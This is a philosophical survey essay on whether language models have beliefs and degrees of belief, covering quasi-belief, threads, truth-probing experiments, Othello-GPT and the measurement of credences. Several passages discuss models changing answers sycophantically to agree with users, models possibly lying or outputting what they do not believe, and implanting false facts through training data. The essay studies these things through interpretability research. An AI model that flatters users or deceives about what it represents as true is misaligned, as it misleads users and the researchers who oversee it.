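Cappelen and Dever treat a model's answers as evidence of belief, much as finding Jones standing over a corpse with a knife is evidence that he is the murderer. Jones could be innocent, and something could answer questions without having a mind, but they argue that these bare possibilities do not weaken the evidence. They take no view on what belief consists in, so they do not say what would make "the model believes that p" true.

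A sceptic will object that premise 1 assumes too much, because only something with a mind can answer a question. Cappelen and Dever reply that people are excellent at detecting minds, and if pressed they would put our reliability at well over 99 per cent. Hardly anyone takes a tree or a refrigerator for a believer, or another person for a mindless object. Many people have now used language models at length and judged that the models answer them, which Cappelen and Dever count as a lot of strong evidence that the models do answer questions.

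This record of success comes from people, animals, trees and refrigerators, none of which were built to produce text like a person's. Language models are trained to do that, so we would expect fluent conversation from them whether or not they had minds. Their fluency is therefore weaker evidence of a mind than a stranger's would be. Shevlin makes a similar point about models' claims to have feelings, which training on human text already explains. But imitation explains correct answers less well. A model that finds the bug in a program nobody has seen before has done more than reproduce the style of people who find bugs. Cappelen and Dever are right that this success calls for an explanation, but a sceptic can agree and still deny that the explanation has to include beliefs.

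### Quasi-belief and degrees of belief

Many philosophers doubt that the right behaviour is enough for belief. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers suggests a way to talk about models without settling this question. A system has a quasi-belief that p if one can interpret its behaviour, by an appropriate scheme, as that of something that believes p. Interpretationists treat this condition as an account of belief itself, but Chalmers uses it only to define quasi-belief and leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are real beliefs. For example, an agent may quasi-believe that the bug is in the login code and quasi-desire to fix it, and a programmer can use this to predict which file it will open.

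Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, finds the term useful but thinks it weakens any claim that uses it. Congdon also thinks philosophers will eventually have to decide whether a model's quasi-beliefs are beliefs. Shevlin proposes that the answer need not be yes or no.

He first distinguishes "deep" mental concepts, which apply only to things with a particular mechanism, from "shallow" ones, which mostly don't require one. Mental imagery is fairly deep. Some people report having no mental images, yet do well on tasks that most people solve by picturing an object rotating. We say they manage without imagery, rather than that they have another kind of imagery. Belief looks shallower. If a friend avoids meat and campaigns against animal farming, we say she believes eating meat is wrong, without needing a brain scan to confirm it.

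Some philosophers use "belief" for a specific human state with its own quirks, such as growing stronger over time if left alone. Language models probably have nothing like that. Shevlin suggests that researchers might look for a more general kind of state that people and language models share, much as biologists count both insect and vertebrate sight as vision even though the two rely on different types of cells to detect light.

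Shevlin suggests that states of this kind could be more or less belief-like on several scales, such as how much they respond to evidence, how freely they combine with other states in reasoning and how much emotion comes with them. On this account, "the model believes that p" is true to a degree, which can differ between scales. Information a model picks up during a conversation may combine freely with other information, but it carries little or no emotion and usually disappears when the conversation ends. Shevlin presents this as a promising approach rather than a finished theory. He does not say how to weigh the scales against each other, so two people could agree where a state falls on every scale and still disagree about whether to use the word "believes".

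### Thermostats, ELIZA and the bar for belief

Critics object that these views make belief far too easy to have. Chalmers agrees in the case of quasi-beliefs, which he calls "cheap", since even a Roomba robot vacuum cleaner with a map of a flat quasi-believes that the flat has a certain layout. Congdon adds that ELIZA could quasi-desire to know more about the people who typed to it, although he thinks ELIZA differs from a language model in kind and not just in degree.

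McCarthy and Dennett were willing to say that simple machines have beliefs. Those who disagree can reply that an explanation in terms of beliefs has to be better than its rivals. For a thermostat it isn't, because "the switch closes when the temperature drops" is just as simple and predicts just as well. It isn't better for ELIZA either, a program that followed a short list of rules, because the hypothesis that it wanted to understand people predicts badly once a conversation gets going. Cappelen and Dever mention a company vice-president who typed to ELIZA without knowing what it was. After four sentences from the program, he replied "this is ridiculous" and asked to talk in person.

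This reply works for thermostats and ELIZA, but a chess computer is harder to exclude because the intentional stance is the best way for most people to predict one. Shevlin answers that its "beliefs" concern a single game and play no part in reasoning about anything else. A language model differs from it in degree, but by a very large degree, since the model's belief-like states cover nearly every subject people write about and it can combine them to reach new conclusions.

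The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses as well as a person by storing a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length and looking up the right one. Most people would say that it believes nothing. Anyone who thinks that behaviour alone settles what a system believes has to disagree. Schwitzgebel points out that, on the behavioural view, even a solid piece of balsa wood would believe that plaid dungarees are hideous if it always acted like someone who believed this. Cappelen and Dever can reply that nobody could build either thing, so neither affects the evidence that a system's answers provide in practice. But if Block's machine has no beliefs, then belief depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, therefore look for internal representations as well as dispositions to act.

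### Answers that change with the wording

An interpreter needs a reasonably steady pattern of behaviour, and a model's answers can change when only the wording of a question does. According to Cappelen and Dever, Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 correctly answered questions such as "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" 79 per cent of the time, but only 33 per cent of the time when it was given the mother's name and asked who she was. If a model believes that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother, it is odd that it can use that belief to answer the first question but not the second.

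A model's answers can also stay the same when they should change. In an old puzzle, a farmer has to take a fox, a chicken and a bag of grain across a river in a boat that holds only him and one of them. ChatGPT solved it. When Cappelen and Dever made the boat big enough for everything, ChatGPT still gave the same long series of crossings, as if it had matched the text to a familiar puzzle without working anything out.

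Cappelen and Dever reply that people do all of this too. Eight-year-olds contradict themselves, make things up and, when a teacher asks for the capital of Missouri, say that they have been in a helicopter, yet nobody concludes that they have no beliefs. Adults and children alike may also recall a fact more easily in one direction than the other. Some of the strange answers also have ordinary explanations. When Cappelen and Dever told ChatGPT to read the puzzle carefully and not assume it was a familiar one, it put everything in the boat.

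The comparison with children shows that believers can be inconsistent, but not that models are consistent enough to have beliefs. No overall error rate could show that, because a system can have beliefs on one subject and none on another. Chalmers thinks that a core of consistency is enough to support many quasi-beliefs, even if a model has none in some areas. Unstable answers about manganese therefore count against a model having beliefs about manganese, but not against it having beliefs about Paris. The examples here come from older models, and many of the failures may be gone, but Phukan and colleagues show that in 2026 the form of a request could still affect whether a leading model used an up-to-date fact.

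Congdon's version of the objection is more troubling. If he tells a model to act as a villain, its quasi-beliefs "invert instantly", and he doubts that a state which one prompt can reverse is worth calling psychological. Much of what a model treats as true does survive a change of role, however. For example, a villain who plans to rob the Louvre will still go to Paris. One could also reply that actors say things on stage that they don't believe, but this comparison works only if something plays the villain as an actor plays a part. Shevlin argues, against people who say that a model is merely playing a role, that ordinary role-play needs a performer with real beliefs and intentions.

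The role a model plays can also change without anyone asking for it. Ward and colleagues found that models' truthfulness stayed steady over a conversation in some settings, but in others it matched the model's earlier behaviour. A model that has given several false answers may therefore keep giving them. Whether its beliefs have changed, or only the role it is playing, depends on what we take the believer to be.

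### What has the belief

"The model believes that p" could be about the trained weights, the assistant character that the weights produce, or one particular conversation. The claim can be true of one of these and false of another. For example, after one agent has read that Anne Hidalgo left office, another copy of the same model running at the same time may still name her as mayor.

Congdon sets out four candidates that Chalmers considers. The first is the model itself, but this is a set of numbers that does nothing until a computer runs it. A particular piece of hardware doesn't qualify either, because it handles many people's chats at once, and a chat can move from one machine to another between messages. The third is a "virtual instance", a single running copy of the model that several machines carry in turn. But a company can switch a conversation from one model to another halfway through,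 and the user still seems to be talking to the same thing.

Chalmers attributes the quasi-beliefs to the thread, a virtual entity tied to one conversation. A thread is a series of processing steps, each of which receives the conversation history from the step before, so the history works rather like memory. He compares the thread to an online shopping cart, which is real even though many computers may maintain it. On this account, the agent's thread quasi-believes that Hidalgo has left office, and the other copy's thread does not.

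The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that no such lasting entity exists. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* quotes him pointing out that one step of a conversation may run in Vancouver, the next in Virginia and the next in Texas. He argues that passing on the text does not make these steps one entity, just as a different doctor at every appointment does not become the same doctor by reading a full transcript of the earlier visits. Birch considers the assistant a character, like Frodo Baggins. His main concern is whether chatbots are conscious companions, and he allows that each step might conceivably reconstruct beliefs and desires from the transcript. His argument therefore counts more against a believer that lasts through the conversation than against beliefs at a single step.

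*Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* answers that two doctors differ in many ways that no transcript records, whereas successive steps of a conversation normally run on identical weights, and the model has only the text to go on. A closer comparison would be an exact copy of a doctor's brain and entire past experience, and it is much less obvious that the copy would be a different doctor. Keeling and Street (2026) also disagree with Birch, but about characters, which they describe as person-like things that a model simulates and that at least appear to have stable dispositions. Congdon makes the unit smaller than Chalmers does. He expects that one could alternate between two companies' models token by token and still get coherent text, so he would tie the thread, if it exists at all, to the production of each token.

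If belief is a pattern in behaviour, there may be no need to choose one bearer for every belief. The answer "Ulaanbaatar" is stable across almost all conversations with a model, so it makes sense to ascribe that belief to the model. The belief that Hidalgo has left office is stable only within one agent's conversation, and a villain's opinions last only as long as the role. Each of these patterns can support predictions, as long as the person making them says which pattern they mean. Schwitzgebel's conditions do give some reason to rule out the smallest candidate bearers, since nothing that exists for a single token could have the stable tendencies that a belief\* requires.

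## The view that belief requires an internal state that tracks truth

Representationalists hold that a system believes a proposition only if it has an internal state that represents the proposition and plays the right causal role in what the system does. Goldstein and Levinstein associate this view with the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske. Representationalists can explain why Ned Block's imaginary machine, which looks up its replies, seems to believe nothing. The machine has no single state that represents Ulaanbaatar as the capital of Mongolia and contributes to every reply that depends on this fact.

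If representationalists are right, researchers have to look inside a language model to find out what it believes. In one respect this is easier than with people, because researchers can read every number in a network, change one and run the network again from the same starting point. But some methods for measuring people's beliefs work less well on language models. For example, an economist can find out which of two events a person thinks is more likely by offering them a dollar if the event they pick happens. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a language model can't receive the dollar and may not care about money.

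### What makes an internal state a representation

Most of the theories that Millière and Buckner survey require that a state reliably carry information about the thing it represents and that the system use that information. The second condition matters because a network can contain information that it never uses. Suppose a network's activity recorded only the list of moves in a board game. A powerful enough probe could learn the rules and correctly work out the position from the moves, even though the network had never done so. Researchers therefore also edit the state and check whether the output changes, as in the experiment that erased grammatical number from a network's activity.

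These conditions don't yet explain how a state could be wrong. Dretske said that a state carries the information that *p* if and only if, given suitable background conditions,

*P*(*p* | state) = 1

A state that occurs only when *p* is true can't be mistaken about *p*. Dretske therefore tied what a state represents to the information it carried while the system was learning, so the state can be mistaken later. Other philosophers require only that the state makes *p* more probable. This allows the state to occur when *p* is false, but it doesn't make those occurrences errors.

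For example, suppose a language model has a state that appears when the input is either a true sentence or a popular misconception, such as the claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The state correlates well with truth, but perfectly with being true or widely believed. If it represents whatever it correlates with best, it represents "true or widely believed", and the model is not mistaken about knuckles. The frog's state for flies and bees raised the same problem, and the usual solution is again to appeal to the state's function.

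Like Cappelen and Dever, Goldstein and Levinstein compare training to natural selection, and they conclude that training gives a network's states functions. They don't think it matters that mutations are random while changes to weights are not. Even if they are right, we still need to know which function a state has. If most texts repeat the misconception about knuckles, a state that detects what people believe could lower the loss in pre-training more than one that detects what is true.

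Once a theory specifies what a state is supposed to represent, researchers can test whether a misrepresentation caused a particular error. Millière and Buckner describe such a test for grammar. Suppose a model produces a plural verb after a singular subject. Researchers can use a probe to check whether the network's activity marks the subject as plural. If it does, they can edit the activity to mark the subject as singular, without changing anything else. If the model then produces the right verb, the false internal state probably caused the error. A similar test for beliefs could distinguish a model that is wrong about who the mayor of Paris is from one that represents the right answer internally but outputs another name. This test would require finding a state that marks propositions as true or false.

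### Four criteria for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein ask whether a model internally tags sentences as true or false and uses these tags, along with other information, to determine its output. They propose four criteria, each a matter of degree, for calling such a tag belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Accuracy requires most of the tags to be right on subjects where the model should know the answers, such as the locations of large cities. A state that tracked only the length of a sentence would fail, because anyone who read it as a truth tag would be right about half the time. Herrmann and Levinstein want beliefs to help explain why models perform so well, and mostly false tags wouldn't explain this. They considered requiring the tags to be reasonable instead, but decided against it because it is hard to say which falsehoods a model should reasonably believe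 after training on much of the internet. However, a model trained on a lot of convincing but false text might have well-supported beliefs that fail the accuracy test, and researchers can already implant individual false facts in this way. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that reasonableness might be the better criterion for models trained on specially chosen data.

Coherence requires the tags to be consistent with one another. A state fails if it marks both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true, or if it marks only one of "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true. The tags must also cover combined sentences, so a method that works for a sentence about Paris and a sentence about Proust must also work when "and" joins them.

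Uniformity requires that one method of reading truth from a model's internal states work across subjects. A state would fail this requirement if a high value meant "true" for sentences about numbers but "false" for sentences about cities. The model would still be tracking truth on both subjects, but someone who had learned to read the state from sentences about numbers would get every sentence about cities wrong. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement because its purpose is to make the states useful to researchers. They accept that a model that tracked truth in a more piecemeal way would still have beliefs in some sense.

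Levinstein and Herrmann had already given an example of a state that fails the criterion of use in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). They imagine someone who makes excellent stock market forecasts by reversing the tips of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts depend entirely on information from the uncle, but they aren't the uncle's beliefs, because the uncle buys the stocks he expects to rise. Similarly, a probe could extract accurate verdicts that the network itself never uses. To check for use, researchers could shift a model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and then ask the model what to take out in the rain. If the model stopped recommending an umbrella, that would be evidence that it had been using the state.

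### Training a probe to detect truth

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built a truth probe that relied on accuracy alone. They put together 6,084 statements on six subjects, about half of them true, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "The hyena has a freshwater habitat". The method has four steps:

1. Feed a statement to the language model.
2. Record the network's activity for the last token at one layer. Information in these models flows only forwards, so earlier tokens can't reflect the whole sentence.
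3. Give the recorded activity, but not the text, to the probe, which returns a number between 0 and 1.
4. Adjust the probe, but not the language model, so that its number moves towards 1 if the statement is true and towards 0 if it is false.

Azaria and Mitchell trained their probes on five subjects and tested them on the sixth, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by learning facts about the subjects it was trained on. The probes did well, and Azaria and Mitchell concluded that the model's internal state reflected whether a statement was true.

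Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment on LLaMA 30b, a model from Meta, and got similar results. Probes trained on other subjects classified 81 to 83 per cent of scientific facts correctly. When they tested the probes on negations of those facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 per cent, below the roughly 50 per cent expected from guessing. This is what we would expect if the probes largely ignored the word "not". Levinstein and Herrmann next trained new probes on all the original statements, including the scientific facts, and on 550 negated statements about companies. These probes still classified only 53 to 60 per cent of the negated scientific facts correctly.

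More training data might fix the problem with negation, but Levinstein and Herrmann think the method has a deeper flaw. To train a probe, researchers need statements they can label as true or false without controversy, which rules out "France is hexagonal" and "We are morally responsible for our choices". For the remaining statements, truth coincides with many other properties, such as being both true and easy to verify online, or being either true or believed by most Westerners. A probe that detected one of these properties instead of truth would do just as well in the tests. The knuckle-cracking state raised the same problem, but here the problem affects the researchers' evidence.

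Collin Burns and colleagues had proposed a method in 2022 that needs no labels. It relies on coherence, and starts from pairs that consist of a sentence and its negation. Let *p*⁺ be the number the probe returns for the sentence and *p*⁻ the number it returns for the negation. Training adjusts the probe to lower the average of this loss over all pairs:

(1 − *p*⁺ − *p*⁻)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a proposition and its negation should. On its own it would allow a probe to return 0.5 every time, so the second term penalises answers close to 0.5. The loss is 0.25 for a probe that returns 0.5 and 0.5, 0.16 for 0.6 and 0.4, and 0.0001 for 0.99 and 0.01. Training therefore pushes the probe towards confident, opposite answers, so its numbers can't be read as the model's credences.

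Nothing in this formula refers to truth. Burns and colleagues hoped that truth would be the property that fitted it best, and they reported accuracy often above 80 per cent and slightly better than that of the models' own answers. Accuracy was lower, at about 62 per cent, for GPT-J, the only model they tested that has the same basic design as ChatGPT.

When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on LLaMA 30b, the probes reached a very low loss but an accuracy of only 50 to 57 per cent. At the last layer, the average output was 0.97 for sentences without a negation and 0.04 for sentences with one. The probe had learned to detect the word "not", which satisfies the formula almost perfectly. Burns and colleagues had included a step to prevent the probe from using this difference, but it didn't work on these sentences.

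A better way of hiding negations would still leave other properties that fit the formula. For instance, the laws of probability guarantee that

*P*(true and widely believed) + *P*(false or not widely believed) = 1

A probe that detected whether a sentence was both true and widely believed could therefore do as well on the test as one that detected truth. Levinstein and Herrmann left open whether language models have beliefs. They argued that tracking truth might well help a model predict text, just as an investor who cares only about profit still needs beliefs about companies, and that only further experiments could show whether models do track truth.

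### What later experiments found

Much of the later research looks for a "truth direction". A network produces a list of numbers for each token, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If the points for true sentences tend to lie on one side and those for false sentences on the other, the direction from one side to the other is a truth direction, and a very simple probe can read it.

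Negation now looks like less of an obstacle. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". They did this at each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. In layers 4 to 10 the probes got nearly all the negated sentences backwards, but in the middle layers they classified them well. It seems that the early layers represent whether a sentence contains "not", and only later layers represent whether it is true. This can't be the whole explanation for the failure in 2023, because Levinstein and Herrmann took their readings from layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer network. However, they used an older model and a different kind of probe.

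Probes can still fail on more complex statements. Poulis and colleagues used sentences such as "Exactly two of Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing and Dortmund are in Germany." On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, probes trained on similar sentences about two cities scored 0.57 on sentences about five. Probes trained on the five-city sentences themselves scored 0.82, so the network's activity did contain information about whether they were true, but in a different form. Probes worked on sums with one operation but did much worse on sums with two or three. The models were small, with two to nine billion weights, and more complex probes might have found something that these missed.

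Levinstein and Herrmann suggested in 2023 that a truth tag might be easier to find if the prompt gave the model a reason to work out whether a sentence was true. Poulis and colleagues found results that partly support this. When they put "Is the following correct?" before each sentence, probes trained on arithmetic became better at classifying simple facts. But the question also changed the truth direction for simple facts almost completely, so a probe trained without the question could fail when it was present. A network may therefore represent truth differently when it is assessing a sentence than when it is merely processing one.

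Studies disagree about whether truth directions are the same across subjects. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that the directions carried over between general-knowledge quizzes but not to more specialised subjects. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple facts generally did better on a broad multiple-choice exam than probes trained on questions from the exam itself.

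In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that models have both general and specialised truth directions. They studied Llama 3.3 70B using sentences about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one of these subjects worked well on the others. But such probes scored only about 0.55 at detecting sycophantic answers, in which the model changed its answer to a science question to agree with a user who claimed expertise. Probes trained on all the data did well on everything, including the sycophantic answers. A general truth direction can therefore exist even when a probe trained on one subject fails to find it.

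Ying and colleagues also tested whether a model uses these directions. They edited the activity of Llama 3.1 8B along one direction at a time and gave it 1,024 factual questions. For each question they measured the ratio of the correct answer's probability to that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Editing along the specialised directions raised this ratio by about 5 per cent on average, while editing along the general direction lowered it by about 7 per cent. The edits mostly changed how strongly the model favoured an answer, and did not reliably change which one it favoured.

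In this experiment, the model did not seem to answer correctly by using the direction that best met the criterion of uniformity, and most of the directions it did use were specialised. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a combination of specialised ones that only the probe combines, just as the average of several forecasts may match none of them. They also suggest that the general direction may have included information about sycophancy that was irrelevant to factual questions. If the first explanation is right, it is evidence against a single store of beliefs but not against beliefs altogether. Uniformity is mainly a convenience for researchers, so a state could be a belief without it, but not if the model never used that state.

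### Othello-GPT

The clearest example of an internal state that a network uses comes from a much smaller system. In the board game Othello, players take turns placing discs and capture their opponent's discs by trapping them between their own. Captured discs change colour, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3". It learned to give high probability to legal moves without being given the rules or a description of the board.

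Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from the network's activity whether each square was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. When the researchers edited the activity so that a square changed colour, the network's predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the edited board. This worked even for positions that no legal game could reach. In another test, they chose one of the four possible opening moves and left every game that began with it out of the training data. The network did just as well on those games, so memorised games can't explain these results.

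Othello-GPT therefore has states that carry information about the board and that it uses to predict moves. Under the theory of function, these states can also be wrong. If training kept a state because it helped the network track whether D3 was black, the state is wrong when it marks D3 as black and D3 is white. *MetaOthello* (2026) extends the result to networks trained on several versions of the game with different rules. A single network used the same representation of the board where the rules agreed and different ones where they conflicted. When the games differed sharply, the network settled on one of them early.

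A later analysis, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), complicated this picture. A person who has learned Othello knows one rule about trapping discs and can apply it anywhere on the board. According to this analysis, the network instead relies on thousands of separate rules, each covering a narrow situation. Some of these rules conflict, but together they give reliable predictions. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss the analysis, as do Millière and Buckner.

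This finding makes it harder to say that Othello-GPT believes the rule of the game, because it may have no state that represents the rule. It is weaker evidence against the claim that the network represents D3 as black, which the editing experiments tested directly. There is no evidence that Othello-GPT uses its representation of the board to simulate possible games. Its states are far more limited than a person's beliefs, because they concern only 64 squares and serve only to predict the next move.

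Testing whether a model uses a truth tag is also harder than testing whether it uses a representation of an Othello board. When a square in that representation changes colour, the rules of the game determine which moves should become legal. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs help both an honest speaker and a liar, even though the two will say different things. Without knowing a model's aims, researchers can't predict exactly how its output should change when they edit what it takes to be true.

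### From representation to belief

Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that language models represent the world. Besides Othello-GPT, they cite a study of Llama 2, whose activity encoded the positions of places and the dates of events in a pattern that closely matched real geography and history. They also cite research that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku produced its answers. The model combined separately stored facts to answer questions, and when it wrote poetry, it activated possible rhymes before writing the line that led to them.

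Fodor himself thought that beliefs must work together with desires to guide behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether models have beliefs, and they think the instability of models' answers may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have minds. One possible reply is that each conversation has its own beliefs, as in Chalmers's account of threads. Another is that a model has a stable aim, such as pleasing the user, and to achieve it, outputs things it doesn't believe. The second reply requires evidence from inside the model, because it implies that the model's outputs are a poor guide to its beliefs.

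This caution is reasonable, because it is possible to represent a proposition without believing it. Someone who denies that Frodo existed still has to represent the proposition that he did. A map of the world inside Llama 2 shows that the network has representations it could use in beliefs about where Paris is. To show that the network takes a proposition about Paris to be true, researchers would need to find something like the truth tag that Herrmann and Levinstein describe, and the evidence for one is mixed.

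Chalmers has proposed a research programme that might avoid some of these difficulties. Millière and Buckner describe his "propositional interpretability" as a search for "generalized propositional attitudes", which are like beliefs and desires but without the features specific to human ones. A specialised truth direction might qualify even if it were unconnected to anything a person would call a desire. Researchers attribute "quasi-beliefs" based on how a system behaves, whereas under this programme they would also know what to look for inside it. The programme would still leave open whether a generalised attitude is similar enough to a belief to be called one.

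Cappelen and Dever think that discoveries about a model's internal states are neither necessary nor sufficient for saying that it has a mental state. They are right that such discoveries aren't necessary as evidence, since people ascribed beliefs to one another for thousands of years without knowing how brains worked. Herrmann and Levinstein partly agree. They looked inside models because models' behaviour provided so little evidence, and in 2024 they could still write that models did not engage in long-term planning. Agents now spend hours repairing software, which provides much more behaviour to interpret.

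But internal states could be necessary for belief even if people can recognise beliefs without first finding those states. People could recognise water long before they knew any chemistry, yet nothing is water unless it is made of H₂O. However, the necessary states may be much less specific than a single internal marker of truth, so failing to find such a marker wouldn't show that a model has no beliefs.

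Cappelen and Dever are more convincing when they say that these discoveries aren't sufficient. The metal strip in an old thermostat carries information about the temperature, turns on the heating and has the function of doing so. It can also be wrong, such as when the sun shines directly on it. It meets all the conditions on representation, but most people would not say that it believes the room is warm. Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria rule out the thermostat, which has no tags for sentences. But a programmer could write a filter that checks sentences against a database of facts, tags them as true or false and blocks the false ones. Its tags could be accurate, coherent, uniform and used, and it would still be odd to say that the filter believed anything.

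Internal evidence can still help decide between explanations that fit the same behaviour. When a model changes its answer to agree with a user who claims to have a doctorate, it may have changed its mind, as a person might on hearing from an expert, or it may only be going along with the user. Probes that Ying and colleagues trained on such cases could detect the sycophantic answers almost perfectly, but probes trained on ordinary facts could not. The network's activity therefore differs when it defers to the user, but it doesn't clearly mark the new answer as false the way it marks "Paris is in Australia" as false. If researchers found such a mark, and found that editing it changed the answer, they would have good evidence that the model had not believed what it told the user.

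## Whether models' degrees of belief can be measured and are coherent

A truth tag of the kind Herrmann and Levinstein describe would sort propositions into true and false, but people also hold some beliefs more firmly than others. Researchers often talk about models this way too, as when they report that two models gave the same answer but one was less confident. This attributes a credence, or degree of belief, to the model. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) argues that researchers generally mean such remarks literally. Many of them want models to be honest about their own uncertainty, which is possible only if models have some.

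Keeling and Street use "credence" to mean a real mental state that combines with desires to cause behaviour. They find it plausible that language models have credences but consider the evidence inconclusive. Probes don't settle whether models have them, because a network's activity could indicate whether a proposition is true without containing anything like a degree of confidence. They also argue that even if models have credences, the usual ways of measuring them may give the wrong numbers.

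### Three ways to measure a credence

The simplest way to measure a model's credence is to ask for it. If a researcher types "How confident are you that Fincher directed Fight Club?" and the model outputs "75%", the researcher records a credence of 0.75. Keeling and Street object that software draws the answer's tokens at random, so the same model could have output another figure. In practice, this randomness may be small. When Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked one model for the same forecasts five times, 95 per cent of its answers were identical every time. But a consistent answer can still differ from the model's credence, because models learn from human text how people talk about confidence. A model may output "75%" because a person would say that in the same context.

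Researchers can also ask the factual question many times and count how often the answers agree. If 95 answers out of 100 name Fincher, they infer a credence of about 0.95. Keeling and Street point out that this share depends on settings that the user chooses. A network first calculates a score *x* for each token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities using a number *T*, the temperature:

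*p*ₖ = e^(*x*ₖ/*T*) / Σᵢ e^(*x*ᵢ/*T*)

Suppose only two answers are possible and their scores differ by 1. The higher-scoring answer has a probability of 0.73 at a temperature of 1, 0.88 at 0.5 and 0.62 at 2. The network is the same in all three cases, so its credence can't have changed. Software can also discard unlikely tokens before sampling one, which makes repeated answers agree more often.

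Keeling and Street think researchers can avoid these distortions by setting the temperature to 1, its usual value in training, and discarding nothing. They still see no reason to assume that the share of answers matches the credence. A person with a credence of 0.7 that it will rain would probably say yes every time if asked a hundred times whether it will.

The remaining method reads the model's next-token probabilities directly, without sampling tokens. Suppose a researcher asks a model whether Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and it assigns probabilities of 0.62 to "Yes", 0.08 to "yes", 0.07 to "No", and 0.23 to all other tokens combined. Researchers need a rule to convert these token probabilities into a credence in the proposition, which Keeling and Street call a bridge principle.

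One rule takes the probability of "Yes", 0.62, as the credence. This ignores "yes", which means the same thing. Adding the two gives 0.70, but then the model's assent and dissent sum to only 0.77, because some probability always goes to irrelevant tokens (Keeling and Street's examples are "triangle" and "Basingstoke"). Dividing assent by the total for assent and dissent corrects for this:

0.70 / (0.70 + 0.07) = 0.70 / 0.77 ≈ 0.91

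Keeling and Street reject this rule too. The other 0.23 may include tokens such as "probably", "perhaps" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to the proposition. The rule gives 0.91 whether most of that 0.23 belongs to "probably" or to "unsure", although the two suggest quite different degrees of confidence. There is also no obvious way to combine a probability of 0.70 for "yes" with one of 0.12 for "probably". The token probabilities can also change if the researcher asks "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" instead, and there is no rule for deciding which wording reveals the credence.

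### The Minimal Assent Connection

Hofweber and colleagues nevertheless define a model's credence by a rule of this kind, which they call the Minimal Assent Connection. The researcher asks "Is it the case that *p*?" and adds up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting, including phrases such as "I couldn't agree more", to get *as*(*p*). The total for all the ways of dissenting is *ds*(*p*). Then

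*cr*(*p*) = *as*(*p*) / (*as*(*p*) + *ds*(*p*))

If the probabilities in the *Fight Club* example came from a question in this form, the model's credence would be 0.91. Counting only "yes" and "no" gives an approximation that is easier to calculate.

Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave out hedged answers. They think a rational speaker says "I am certain" only when their credence is high. If such phrases helped determine the credence, nobody could check whether the model used them appropriately. This is a good reason to leave out "I am certain", but it doesn't explain why a model that puts most of its probability on "unsure" should count as confident because "yes" is slightly more probable than "no".

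The rule avoids the problem of wording by choosing one wording, which makes the number well defined. But this doesn't show that the number functions as a credence in the model's behavior. Hofweber and colleagues also restrict the rule to "revealed belief", since it would give the wrong result for a model that lies.

### Why credences should be coherent

Credences are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. For example, someone's credences in a claim and in its negation should add up to 1. The traditional argument for this rule uses bets. It assumes that a person with a credence of 0.60 in a claim will pay up to 0.60 for a ticket that returns 1 if the claim is true. If the person also has a credence of 0.55 in the negation, they will buy tickets on both for a total of 1.15. Exactly one ticket will return 1, so they are certain to lose 0.15. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch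 book. In the 1930s the mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of credences is coherent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against it.

A language model doesn't lose money, so the bets matter only as a way of detecting inconsistency. Hofweber and colleagues rely instead on an argument about accuracy from the philosopher James Joyce. One can measure inaccuracy by squaring the distance between each credence and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false) and adding the results. Credences of 0.60 in a claim and 0.55 in its negation score 0.463 if the claim is true and 0.563 if it is false. Coherent credences of 0.525 and 0.475 score 0.451 and 0.551. They are closer to the truth either way, so anyone who aims at truth has a reason to prefer them. Joyce proved that for any incoherent credences, there are coherent ones that are more accurate whichever claims turn out to be true.

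Hofweber and colleagues conclude that only some models ought to be coherent. A base model's states work properly if they help to predict text, and the texts it learns from contradict one another, so a base model with a credence above 0.5 in both a claim and its negation may have learned its data well. They call base models arational, like toasters, because the norms of rationality don't apply to them. The norms do apply once truth becomes a standard for a model's states, which can happen through post-training that rewards truthfulness, a camera that works as a sense organ, or training on text that developers chose for being true. A model held to that standard would be irrational if its credences were incoherent. This conclusion depends on the disputed claim that training can give a model truth as an aim.

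### Tests of the probability axioms

Freedman and Toni (2025) concluded in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* that the models of that time lacked coherent probabilistic beliefs. Later results vary widely with the model and the method of measurement.

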